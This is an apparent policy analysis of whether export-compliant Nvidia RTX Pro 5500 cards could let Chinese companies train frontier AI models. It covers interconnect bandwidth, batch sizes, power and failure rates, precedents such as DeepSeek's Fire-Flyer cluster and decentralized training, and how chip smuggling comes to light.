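Suppose eight cards share one layer of a model with a width of 8,192, meaning that it represents each token as a list of 8,192 numbers. The layer has about 805 million weights. Processing 8,192 tokens in the forward pass, which produces the model's predictions, takes 2 × 805 million × 8,192 ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ operations. If each card runs at 150 trillion operations per second, half its legal maximum, the eight cards need 11 milliseconds.

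The cards also have to combine their results twice. Each result contains 8,192 × 8,192 two-byte numbers, or 134 MB. In an all-reduce among eight cards, each card receives 1.75 times that amount, about 235 MB.

Nvidia's figures of 128 GB per second for PCIe and 900 for NVLink count both directions, so the speed in one direction is 64 GB per second for PCIe and 450 for NVLink. Each exchange therefore takes 3.7 milliseconds over PCIe and 0.52 over NVLink. Two exchanges add 7.3 milliseconds over PCIe, or about 1 millisecond over NVLink, to the 11 milliseconds of computing.

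Training also has a backward pass, which calculates the gradients. It needs twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass but about the same number of exchanges, so the overall share of time spent waiting is lower. The next table covers both passes and assumes that cards cannot compute while they exchange data. Its last two columns use speeds that Luo and colleagues measured on RTX 5090s, first with direct transfers between cards and then with Nvidia's standard driver:

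| Cards sharing a layer | Computing time | Waiting, PCIe at rated speed | Waiting, direct transfers | Waiting, standard driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 132 ms | 6% | — | — |
| 4 | 66 ms | 16% | 21% | 43% |
| 8 | 33 ms | 31% | 51% | 66% |

The measured speeds are much lower than the rated speed. Nvidia's standard driver does not let gaming cards send data directly to each other over PCIe, so each transfer has to go through the host computer's memory. Eight cards had an effective all-reduce speed of 14.75 GB per second this way, and 27.34 GB per second with a modified driver that allowed direct transfers.

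Better software can recover some of the lost speed. *LLMQ* (2025) found that Nvidia's standard communication library left the PCIe links in a workstation with four RTX 4090s largely unused, and that copying data another way used them much better. Nvidia could also support features on the Pro 5500 that it withholds from gaming cards, so the two may perform differently.

NVLink's rated speed is seven times that of PCIe, but this overstates the H100's advantage. An H100 also computes about 3.3 times as fast as a Pro 5500 at its legal maximum, so it needs data sooner. If both chips compute at half their peak speed and their links run at their rated speeds, eight H100s finish the layer about 3.9 times as fast as eight Pro 5500s. PCIe therefore widens the gap only moderately, from 3.3 to 3.9 times, unless real transfers are as slow as those measured with the standard driver.

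### Training without splitting layers

Luo and colleagues used only data and pipeline parallelism, without tensor parallelism. This suits the cards. For example, a 96-layer model of the kind described above has about 77 billion weights. At 16 bytes per weight, four layers need 52 GB and fit on one Pro 5500, so 24 cards can hold the whole model.

Each card takes about 350 milliseconds to process 8,192 tokens in the forward pass. It then sends 134 MB to the next card, which takes 2.1 milliseconds at PCIe's rated speed. Even a transfer several times slower would hardly matter.

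Each card in the pipeline sits idle until the cards before it have finished. Developers reduce this idle time by splitting each batch, the text processed between two updates of the weights, into small pieces that enter the pipeline one after another. With P stages and m pieces, the share of time the cards are idle is (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m). For 24 stages, this is 49% with 24 pieces and 19% with 96.

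A developer can also give each card several separate groups of layers, so that every piece passes through the pipeline more than once. The cards then wait less but exchange more data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe a newer schedule that uses more memory but removes the idle time completely if the batch has at least 2P − 1 pieces, which is 47 in this example.

This is a bigger problem for very large runs, because every pipeline needs its own 47 pieces. If each piece has 2,048 tokens, one pipeline needs about 96,000 tokens per batch. With 100,000 cards there would be about 4,170 pipelines, so the batch would need about 400 million tokens.

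That is far more text than a training run can use efficiently. A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient, but above a point called the critical batch size, more text barely improves each update. Epoch AI notes that GPT-3 and Falcon-180B used batches of 4 million tokens. It also cites a formula by Zhang and colleagues for the critical batch size, 17.75 × D^0.47 for a run on D tokens. For 20 trillion tokens, this gives about 32 million, enough to occupy fewer than 8,000 cards.

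To use more cards, the developer has to bring back some tensor parallelism and cut the batch into smaller pieces. If four cards share each layer and each piece has about 650 tokens, a batch of 32 million tokens can occupy 100,000 cards. Each card then computes for about 1 second per batch and spends 0.2 to 0.7 seconds on tensor exchanges, depending on the driver.

The copies of the model also have to combine their gradients over the network between servers. In Luo and colleagues' cluster, each server of eight cards had a 400-gigabit connection, or about 6 GB per second per card. At that speed, combining the gradients would take another 0.5 seconds. If the cards did all of this in sequence, their utilisation would be 22–29%, close to the 25% assumed at the start.

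This simple estimate leaves out failures, network congestion and several smaller calculations. It suggests that 100,000 cards could work on one model at a reduced but useful speed, but that 700,000 cards arranged the same way would need batches of about 220 million tokens. If the layers were twice as wide and the developer used twice as much text, about 280,000 cards could work together with a similar amount of waiting. The 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that 700,000 cards could perform is therefore more realistic as the total for several runs than for a single model.

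Luo and colleagues saw the same effect in a small experiment. When they went from 24 to 96 cards with the same batch size, the speed of each card fell 19%, from 238 to 192 trillion operations per second. They attributed this partly to combining gradients, which took up more of each step.

Mixture-of-experts models would probably be harder to train on the cards. They do less arithmetic per token than an ordinary model with the same number of weights, but the cards still have to send tokens to the experts in every layer. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that each token goes to only one expert per layer, which is favourable because sending it to several would increase the traffic.

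Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also estimated how far conventional clusters can grow. With H100s and their fast links, utilisation in a three-month run begins to fall at around 10²⁸ FLOP, 20 times the estimate for Grok 4. Runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are impossible, because so many steps must happen in sequence that signals have too little time to travel between chips. This upper limit is irrelevant to any collection of cards that China could buy. Utilisation must begin to fall in smaller runs with the cards than with H100s, since each card has less than half as much link speed relative to its computing speed, but no one appears to have published a figure.

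Another approach is to let groups of cards train almost independently and exchange results only occasionally. According to Epoch AI, the largest models trained this way over the internet used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models such as Grok 4.

### Power, space and failures

At 600 watts each, 700,000 cards would draw 420 megawatts. To estimate the resources that Grok 4 used, Epoch AI multiplied GPU power by 2.03 to include other hardware such as processors and switches, and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. With the same multipliers, the cards would need about 1 gigawatt. The figure could be lower, since the 2.03 multiplier comes from H100 servers, which have faster networks.

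Epoch AI also assumes that average power during training is about three-quarters of the peak. On that assumption, a 100-day run on all the cards would use about 1,840 gigawatt-hours of electricity. That is roughly six times the 310 gigawatt-hours Epoch AI estimates for training Grok 4, and the run would perform slightly less arithmetic than Grok 4's training did.

The cards would need much more electricity than OpenAI's hardware to provide the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing hardware at the end of 2025, equivalent to 1.74 million H100s. Excluding cooling, the 700,000 cards and their servers would draw nearly half as much electricity as that hardware but provide at most 12% of its computing power.

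Cost would be less of an obstacle. At the reported order price, the cards would cost about $8 billion. If that is spread evenly over five years of use, 100 days would account for about $440 million. Power would add between $150 million and $370 million at the electricity prices Epoch AI assumes for Grok 4. The total would be roughly $600 million to $800 million, excluding servers and networks, compared with an estimated $490 million for training Grok 4. ByteDance or Alibaba could probably afford that if it could get the cards.

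The buildings and networks would have to be very large. With eight cards per server, as in Luo and colleagues' cluster, 700,000 cards would need 87,500 servers. Each server in that cluster used two network ports, so the servers alone would take up 175,000 switch ports, and more switches would have to connect those switches to each other. 許 argues in *黃仁勳風波未平息 中國企業改買英偉達「RTX Pro 5500」逾千萬顆* that the bottleneck has widened from access to particular chips to power, cooling, data-centre space and fast network equipment.

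Cards would also fail often. If each card failed once every five years, a cluster of 700,000 would lose one about every four minutes. A cluster of 100,000 H100s with the same failure rate would lose one about every 26 minutes. Because all the cards have to finish their work before the next update, one failure can stop the whole run until engineers or software replace the card and restart from the last saved copy. Epoch AI considers failures an engineering problem that does not fundamentally limit the size of a run. But slower chips make the problem harder, because a company needs more of them.

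### Drivers, licences and support

Nvidia also makes gaming cards harder to use in large clusters through its software and contracts. Luo and colleagues found that Nvidia's standard driver blocked two features that the RTX 5090 hardware supports: direct transfers between cards, and exchanging data with other servers without going through the host's memory. They modified the software for their own cluster, but warned that Nvidia does not support such changes and that they can slow down some machines. Enabling the network feature more than doubled the effective all-reduce speed across three servers, from 8.87 to 19.93 GB per second.

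Luo and colleagues say the 5090 is not widely available for public rental because the driver licence bans gaming cards from data centres. They estimated their own costs from what they paid for hardware and electricity. IAPS says owners who put gaming cards in data centres have limited access to support and warranties. It recommends that manufacturers deny them any support or warranty if the data centre is in a country of concern.

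A lack of support from Nvidia would matter more in a large run than in a laboratory, because a company training on 100,000 cards at once needs faults fixed quickly, while a university can live with a driver fault on 96. Companies that bought Pro 5500s lawfully would be better placed to get support, since Nvidia designed that card for professional use, but they could still lose it if Nvidia objected to a particular installation.

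### The 256-card rack

The 256-card server rack that Nvidia has reportedly put on hold could have solved some of the practical problems. About 2,730 such racks would hold 700,000 cards, and Nvidia could have designed and tested the power supply, cooling and networking as one system.

The cards alone would draw 154 kilowatts per rack. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's rack of 72 GB200 data-centre chips draws about 132 kilowatts, including the other server parts. A data centre built for ordinary servers could not simply replace its racks with these.

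The reports do not describe the rack's internal links. Putting 256 cards in one rack would shorten the cables and could allow better switches, but each card would still exchange data through its PCIe slot. The rack would therefore probably improve reliability and installation more than the speed of tensor parallelism.

Nvidia has a legal reason to wait. A rack of 256 cards closely resembles a data-centre product, so BIS could decide that cards sold in it no longer count as civilian and need a licence.

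The US restriction on Chinese supercomputers could also apply. If the Pro 5500 matches the RTX Pro 6000D in general 32-bit arithmetic, just over eight racks would reach the restriction's threshold of 200 quadrillion operations per second. Cards training one model together look much more like a single system than cards each answering users' questions independently, so the restriction may be a bigger obstacle to training than to inference.

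### How much slower are the cards?

IAPS is fairly optimistic about the technical problems. Once engineers had dealt with drivers, physical size and support, it expected gaming cards to be only somewhat slower, mainly because of their lower peak arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. It estimated the gap in training speed at a factor of three in 2025, rising to five by 2035.

The calculations above partly support this. An H100 has 3.3 times the peak speed of a Pro 5500 at its legal maximum, and about four times the training speed if eight chips share each layer and the links work as rated. Assuming 25% utilisation for the Pro 5500 implies a much larger gap. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time, or about 100,000 chips running for 100 days. Each chip would have performed about 565 trillion operations per second, 7.5 times the 75 trillion assumed for a Pro 5500.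 If the true gap were only threefold, 700,000 cards could perform about 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, provided that enough of them could work together.

IAPS's forecast for 2035 looks too optimistic about the cards China can legally buy, because the export threshold caps their speed while Nvidia keeps releasing faster data-centre chips. Restricted gaming cards such as the RTX 5090 may follow the forecast more closely.

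Journalists have generally been more sceptical than IAPS. Reuters' account in The Indian Express contrasts the Pro 5500, a workstation card, with the H200 and B300, which Nvidia designed to be linked in large numbers for the most demanding training. In *Nvidia will sell a special version of its most powerful GPU*, about the earlier 6000D, TechRadar expected Chinese cloud companies to make up for weaker cards by buying more. It called the extra cost and power "just a numbers game", but also described such workarounds as inherently inefficient.

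Adding cards works well for inference, where each card can answer different users, but it helps training only until the batch becomes too large or the cards spend too much time exchanging data. IAPS thought a well-resourced effort could produce a supercomputer with hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards. The batch calculation suggests that a single run could use the lower end of that range, but there is much less reason to think engineering alone would let one company train a single model on 700,000 cards.

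### What frontier training needs in 2026

By the time the cards arrive, frontier training runs may be much larger than Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold per year since 2020. If the largest runs followed that trend from Grok 4's release, they would reach about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026 and 2.8 × 10²⁸ by the end of 2027, about 60 times what 700,000 cards could perform in 100 days. These figures are extrapolations, and Epoch AI does not know of any run larger than Grok 4's.

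A model's competitiveness also depends on more than raw compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, although xAI had pretrained it on more data than any other model. Epoch AI estimates that training Claude Opus 4 took about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but labels the estimate speculative. At the assumed speed, about 230,000 Pro 5500s could match that in 100 days. That number of cards is within the range that the batch calculation allows for a wide model, and is only a third of the expected deliveries.

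Companies also need compute for experiments before the final run. An Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer said developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit to a long and expensive pretraining run. Companies need chips to serve their existing users, too. A company's total compute may therefore be a better guide to its prospects than the size of its largest possible run.

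By that measure, the cards would leave Chinese companies far behind. All 700,000 would equal at most 212,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone had about 209,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, three years before the last of the cards are due. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* says that 280,000 H200s would match Colossus 2, a single xAI data centre, as it stood in March 2026. Reaching the same arithmetic speed would take about 920,000 compliant cards, and several Chinese companies will have to share the 700,000.

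Those companies may prefer to use other chips for their largest models. Alibaba said in November 2026 that it was training its next Qwen model on chips it developed itself, and DeepSeek was working with Huawei to pretrain its next model, according to Korea JoongAng Daily.

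## What has been trained on comparable hardware?

The closest evidence comes from China. In December 2026 Liu reported, citing three people with direct knowledge, that companies including ByteDance had trained AI models by linking large numbers of Nvidia's desktop cards. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, these were early tests in which the companies used the Pro 5500 to pretrain small models. The model sizes, the number of cards and their utilisation are not public.

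The number of cards was probably modest. Buyers expected only several thousand Pro 5500s by the end of 2026. At the earlier assumed speed of 75 trillion operations per second each, 1,000 cards running for a month would perform about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. That could train a model with 7 billion weights, which most developers would still call small, on 4.6 trillion tokens. The companies may therefore have trained small models simply because they had few cards. Linking more cards adds computing power but also raises electricity use and running costs (정, 2026, *중, 美 규제 피해 엔비디아 PC용 GPU 대량 확보*).

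Older and smaller projects give more detail. To see how far they are from the frontier, we can estimate the size of a frontier run in mid-2026. Extrapolating from Grok 4 gives about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the capacity of existing data centres supports that figure. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site can train at about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, or 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculates that the site could do around 70 runs of GPT-4's size in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took.

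No known run is that large. Using Grok 4 as the benchmark would shrink every gap below by a factor of five (0.7 orders of magnitude).

### Language models on gaming cards

Puro-2B, the Tsinghua model with about 2 billion weights, appears to have had the largest published pretraining run on gaming cards. Luo and colleagues first trained it on 439 billion tokens in 10.4 days with 24 RTX 5090s, then on another 960 billion tokens in 7.2 days with 96 cards. At 6 FLOP per weight per token, the two stages took about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP in total, and an estimate from the cards' measured speed is almost the same. On 15 tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and knowledge, the model beat Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B and came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B.

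Luo and colleagues put the cost at less than $6,900, but this covers only the GPU time for the final run, not experiments, failed runs, data preparation, networks or staff. They assumed that a 5090 costs $0.31 an hour, based on their own cost spread over five years, but used a public rental price of $4 an hour for an H200. Their finding that the 5090 provides 2.7 times as much computing per dollar therefore partly reflects the difference between an owner's cost and a rental price, although they say some private providers confirmed similar rents.

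Luo and colleagues did 72% of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which made training about a third more efficient after allowing for a slight loss of quality. *LLMQ* warns that low precision often works in short runs and fails in longer ones. But Luo and colleagues adapted their method from the one DeepSeek used for its much larger V3 model, so low precision is unlikely to be what keeps gaming-card runs small.

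Other gaming-card projects are much smaller. *LLMQ* pretrained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, using four RTX 4090s in one workstation. That is about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or five days at the speed it measured. In a speed test, the same workstation processed 3,400 tokens per second with a 32-billion-weight model, at 51% utilisation. Training such a model on 640 billion tokens, or 20 per weight, would take about six years at that speed.

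*Asuka-FM* (2026) trained an image generator on a single RTX 4090 in 149 hours. The run cost about $49 and used about 6.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, at about 51% utilisation. The gaming card completed each step twice as fast as an A40, an older data-centre GPU with twice the memory. If a model fits on one card, a recent gaming card can train it faster than an older data-centre GPU.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular task, suits the cards better because it needs far less arithmetic. *LLMQ* fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on school mathematics problems and raised its score from 6% to about 36%. A 14-billion-weight Qwen model rose from 14% to about 80%, but it had scored 84% before fine-tuning when its prompt included five worked examples, so fine-tuning probably taught it more about how to present its answers than about how to do mathematics.

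Puro-2B, the largest of these runs, used about five orders of magnitude less compute than frontier runs. Most of that gap comes from a lack of money and cards. By the batch-size calculation, about 280,000 Pro 5500s could work on one very wide model. At the assumed speed, they would perform 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, four orders of magnitude more than Puro-2B. The last order of magnitude is closer to a hard limit, because extra cards beyond that number would add little to a single run.

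This assumes that utilisation stays near 25% as the number of cards grows almost 3,000-fold from Puro-2B's 96. No published run has tested this assumption. The models are also much smaller than the size at which fast links become standard. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends servers with NVLink for training models with 70 billion weights or more.

### DeepSeek's cluster of PCIe cards

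DeepSeek has trained language models on PCIe cards at a larger scale, though with data-centre chips. Its Fire-Flyer 2 cluster, which dates from 2021, before the US controls, contains 10,000 PCIe A100s. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi et al., 2024) reports that the cluster achieves about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's own A100 servers at half the cost. The 80% figure seems to rest mainly on matrix multiplication tests, in which each chip reached 83% of the speed of its counterpart in Nvidia's server, so it is weak evidence of how well the cluster trains large models.

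The savings came from both the servers and the network. A cluster of Nvidia's servers would have needed 1,320 network switches, but DeepSeek used 122. It gave each eight-GPU server a single 200-gigabit network connection, while Nvidia's server has nine.

DeepSeek compensated with software. GPUs normally add up their gradients among themselves, which takes up their links and some of their computing time. DeepSeek's program copied the gradients to each server's main memory, where the CPU added them and exchanged only the total with other servers. The GPUs could keep computing while this happened. The program moved 6.3 to 8.1 GB per second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's standard library.

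In a test with a 13-billion-weight Llama model, going from 64 to 512 GPUs cut the time per update from 64.1 to 9.7 seconds. Eight times as many GPUs therefore gave 6.6 times the speed, an efficiency of 82%, though An and colleagues report 91%. Each update covered about 8.4 million tokens, so each of the 512 GPUs performed roughly 131 trillion operations per second, or 42% of its peak. That is much higher than the 25% assumed for 100,000 Pro 5500s, but the test used far fewer GPUs.

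A mixture-of-experts model was harder to scale. Relative to a test on 40 GPUs, its efficiency was 93% on 320 GPUs and 76% on 640. DeepSeek planned its next design for mixture-of-experts models and intended to give every GPU its own network connection, as Nvidia's newer servers do. Its engineers evidently did not expect software alone to make up for a cheap network.

When DeepSeek began training large language models, it also added NVLink bridges, which join pairs of cards at 600 GB per second. Owners of Pro 5500s can't add these bridges. But the Pro 5500's PCIe slot is twice as fast as the A100's, and at its legal maximum the card has about the same arithmetic speed, so it would be better balanced than an A100 without bridges.

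The bridges also accounted for 43% of the GPU errors that DeepSeek recorded in a year. The cluster saves its progress every five minutes to limit the work lost when something fails. That works for 10,000 chips, but a cluster of 700,000 cards could have failures more often than every five minutes.

An and colleagues report speed tests, not the total compute of a finished run. If 512 GPUs ran at the speed of the Llama test for 100 days, they would perform 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/4,000 of frontier training compute. At the same speed per GPU, all 10,000 would perform about 1.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, about 1/200 of frontier training compute.

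This gap is mostly due to money and chips. Fire-Flyer's chips are equivalent to about 3,150 H100s, while Epoch AI says the largest data centres hold about 300,000. A company could match Fire-Flyer's peak speed with about 10,400 Pro 5500s, just over half the number that Tansun alone has ordered. They would cost about $114 million at the expected price of about $11,000 each.

### Training over slow networks

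Other developers have trained models over links much slower than PCIe, though ordinary data parallelism would be far too slow for this. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek V3 over a 60-megabit home connection would take eight days per update, so the full training run would last about 5,000 years.

A method called DiLoCo reduces how often groups of chips exchange data. Each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the groups combine their changes and continue from the same weights. DiLoCo's developers found that groups could train separately for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality.

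Communicating less often sometimes makes the model noticeably worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model on eight machines with 100-megabit links. When the machines exchanged results every 100 steps, utilisation was 36%. Exchanging them every 1,000 steps raised utilisation to 85%, but perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2.

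The American company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens with up to 112 H100s. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the groups of GPUs computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging results. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) gives 8.3 minutes for the exchange. Exchanges therefore took up only 16–18% of the time. Epoch AI found the model about as capable as a small Qwen model trained with similar compute.

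*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what appears to be the largest such run of 2026. The run trained a 72-billion-weight model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and anyone with suitable hardware could take part.

The participants exchanged results every 30 steps. For every 4,096 numbers, they sent only the 64 with the largest changes, and each took 14 bits (2 for the value and 12 for its position) instead of the usual 32. Sending fewer numbers and using fewer bits for each reduced the data in each exchange 146-fold. The program saved what it left out and added it to later exchanges.

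The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, compared with 65.6% for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as many tokens. LLaMA-2-70B did better on some other tests. The comparison isn't controlled because the two models used different data, but it shows that slow links don't necessarily ruin a model of this size. Earlier models trained over the internet did much worse. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-weight model from Nous Research, scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give.

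Covenant-72B, however, used data-centre chips rather than gaming cards. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which exchanged data with one another locally at every step. Only the traffic between participants went over the internet. At 16 bytes per weight, a participant with Pro 5500s would need about 14 of them just to hold the model and the data structures needed to train it.

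Pluralis Research has a method better suited to small cards. It splits the model between participants, so no one has to hold all of it, and compresses the intermediate results up to 100-fold. Pluralis has trained an 8-billion-weight model this way and a 7.5-billion-weight one on a volunteer network. *DiLoCoX* (2025) claims to have trained a much larger model, with more than 100 billion weights, on slowly linked clusters. But the compute a run uses depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of weights.

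The next table compares the main training runs with a frontier run of 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The Fire-Flyer figure is the compute the whole cluster could deliver in 100 days.

| Run | Hardware | Weights and tokens | Total FLOP | Powers of ten short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asuka-FM* | 1 RTX 4090 | Image model | 6.6 × 10¹⁹ | 7.6 |
| *LLMQ* | 4 RTX 4090s | 1.5 billion, 30 billion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 7.0 |
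| Puro-2B | 24, then 96 RTX 5090s | 2 billion, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.7 × 10²² | 5.2 |
| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 112 H100s | 10 billion, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² | 4.6 |
| Covenant-72B | At least 8 B200s per participant | 72 billion, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ | 3.7 |
| Fire-Flyer 2 (capacity) | 10,000 PCIe A100s | — | 1.13 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 |

### Are slow networks a hard limit?

Experts have disagreed about whether decentralized training can work at frontier scale. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, Erdil argued that training a frontier model across ordinary networked computers is almost impossible, but that spreading it over several small data centres might work. Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that training over the internet was probably feasible even at frontier scale. It expected such projects to be limited mainly by how many chips they could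 gather, and less by bandwidth.

The two positions are closer than they look, because Epoch AI was considering newer compression methods, many of which nobody had yet combined or tested at scale. Covenant-72B has since combined several of them successfully, though a frontier run uses nearly 10,000 times as much compute.

Epoch AI also found that these projects' compute had grown about 20-fold per year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates the projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubted that the growth could last that long. Covenant-72B gives that doubt some support, since its compute falls within the range Epoch AI had already given for earlier runs, 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP.

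Unlike a volunteer project, a company like ByteDance can buy its own cards, put them in a few large data centres and connect these with private fibre. Distance alone does not seem to be a hard limit. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that developers have already trained several frontier models across more than one data centre, and Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart.

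DiLoCo could ease the batch-size problem with Pro 5500s. A company could divide 700,000 cards into eight groups and let each train its own copy of the model for a while. Epoch AI says that going from one group to eight reduces performance as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If that held at this scale, the 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP the cards could perform in 100 days would be equivalent to about 3 × 10²⁶, a little less than a factor of ten below the frontier. No one has published a test with groups anywhere near this large, and the company would have to own every card China expects by the end of 2027.

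Slow links matter less for some later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers, a program scores them, and the developer trains the model on the scored answers. Prime Intellect spread this work over more than 800 machines for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights. The machines that wrote the answers could work with a slightly outdated copy of the model, and they used four times as much compute as the machines that adjusted the weights.

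Generating answers is inference, which is what Chinese companies mainly want the Pro 5500 for. The cards could therefore contribute to a frontier model without being used to pretrain it, although their slow memory would limit how fast each one generated answers. Prime Intellect trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a centralised cluster, so it is not further evidence for the method.

### Does better software undercut the controls?

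*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argues that efficient software undermines limits based on hardware performance, because it lets Chinese companies train leading models on permitted chips. Its main example is Hunyuan-Large, an open model that Tencent released in November 2024. According to the model's documentation, Tencent trained it on H20s, which Nvidia could sell to China without a licence at the time. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, 16-bit numbers and software that divides the data structures used in training among many chips. The paper reports that the model matched or beat leading open models on several tests.

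This is good evidence that slow arithmetic alone doesn't prevent a company from training a strong model. Gupta and colleagues say the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, but this can't refer to arithmetic speed, because that would give it a TPP of almost 12,000, far above the threshold of 4,800 that applied to data-centre chips. The threshold limits the H20 to 0.30 of an H100's arithmetic speed, the same ceiling as the Pro 5500, so their example is stronger evidence than they realised.

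The Pro 5500 is much weaker than the H20 on memory and links between chips. The H20's memory is nearly three times as fast, and Tencent's training program used direct transfers between chips in different servers, a feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre GPUs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that gaming cards communicate more slowly without it. Because Tencent had this feature, Hunyuan-Large doesn't show that software could make up for its absence in a run of similar size.

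Their other examples involve restricted chips. Tencent used A100s for an image model, and researchers connected with the company used eight H100s for a video-game model. These cases may show that Chinese developers had stockpiled, smuggled or rented restricted hardware, but they provide little evidence of what software can do with permitted hardware.

The argument also depends on what the controls are meant to achieve. Better software lowers the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability, so a limit on compute meant to keep China below that level will become less effective. If the aim is to keep Chinese companies behind American ones, better software helps them less, because American companies can use most of the same techniques on faster chips. Luo and colleagues, for example, estimate that reordering their training data and averaging several versions of the model made part of their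 training 2.4 times as cost-effective. A developer with H200s could use the same methods.

Research on training over slow links is a partial exception, since it helps most where fast links are scarce. But large American companies study it too. Google DeepMind and Google Research produced *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), and Epoch AI says such companies are interested partly because the methods let them reuse older hardware and cope with failures.

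## Could a large effort be hidden?

A Chinese company that buys export-compliant cards has no legal reason to hide them, but Washington could tighten the rules if the purchases grew large enough to alarm it. The cautious buyer in IAPS's baseline scenario holds back for this reason, but Chinese companies have not shown such restraint with the Pro 5500. A smuggler of restricted RTX 5090s has a stronger reason to hide them, because discovery can lead to prosecution.

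Noticing a large effort would not necessarily stop it. It is also much easier to notice that many cards are going to China than to find out how companies use them there. A company could openly order 100,000 cards without disclosing that it was using them all to train one model.

### Purchases and trade records

Few companies make and distribute the cards, and someone at one of them will probably talk about a very large order. The press reported orders for the Pro 5500 within weeks of its launch, but the totals differed so widely that outsiders could not tell how many cards would arrive.

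The US government may know less about the lawful cards than about the restricted ones. Exporters have to tell BIS about sales of the full RTX 5090 to China, but the chip rules don't require this for cards outside 3A090. These cards are also made in Asia and may never pass through an American port.

Trade statistics should roughly show the $8 billion or so that 700,000 cards would cost. But customs categories are broad, and cards for AI can appear in the same category as other computer parts. Trade data are better at exposing smuggling, because lawful shipments leave no mismatch between countries' records. Chinese and Malaysian records do show a mismatch, and Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* dates that suspicious trade to between April 2024 and June 2025.

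C4ADS (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to China by three routes, using a different kind of record for each. Chinese government documents showed that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, usually as a small part of a much larger contract. Trade data showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS used company records to identify Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and whose ultimate owners may have ties to China.

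The first two routes account for about 500 chips, if the chips in the shipments cost as much as those the universities bought. That is roughly a thousandth of the number Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention, and it considers its totals almost certainly too low. Records like these can confirm that a route exists, but they are not a reliable basis for estimating how many chips pass through it.

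Comparing imports with an inventory gives a better idea of quantity. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Fernholz notes in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Nvidia had vouched for those sites after its staff visited them. Evidently a visit can confirm that a data centre is real without accounting for every chip the owner has bought. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing 50,000 went to China.

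### How much smuggling comes to light?

Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, but this figure is very uncertain. Epoch AI gives a range of 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so it based its assumption partly on the rates for tax evasion (about 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate for chips than for some other illicit goods, because catching a repeat offender can also reveal earlier shipments.

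An effort made up of many smuggling operations is harder to keep secret than any one of them. If there are ten operations, each with an independent 25% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one comes to light is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. Outsiders would then know that smuggling was taking place, but they could easily underestimate its scale.

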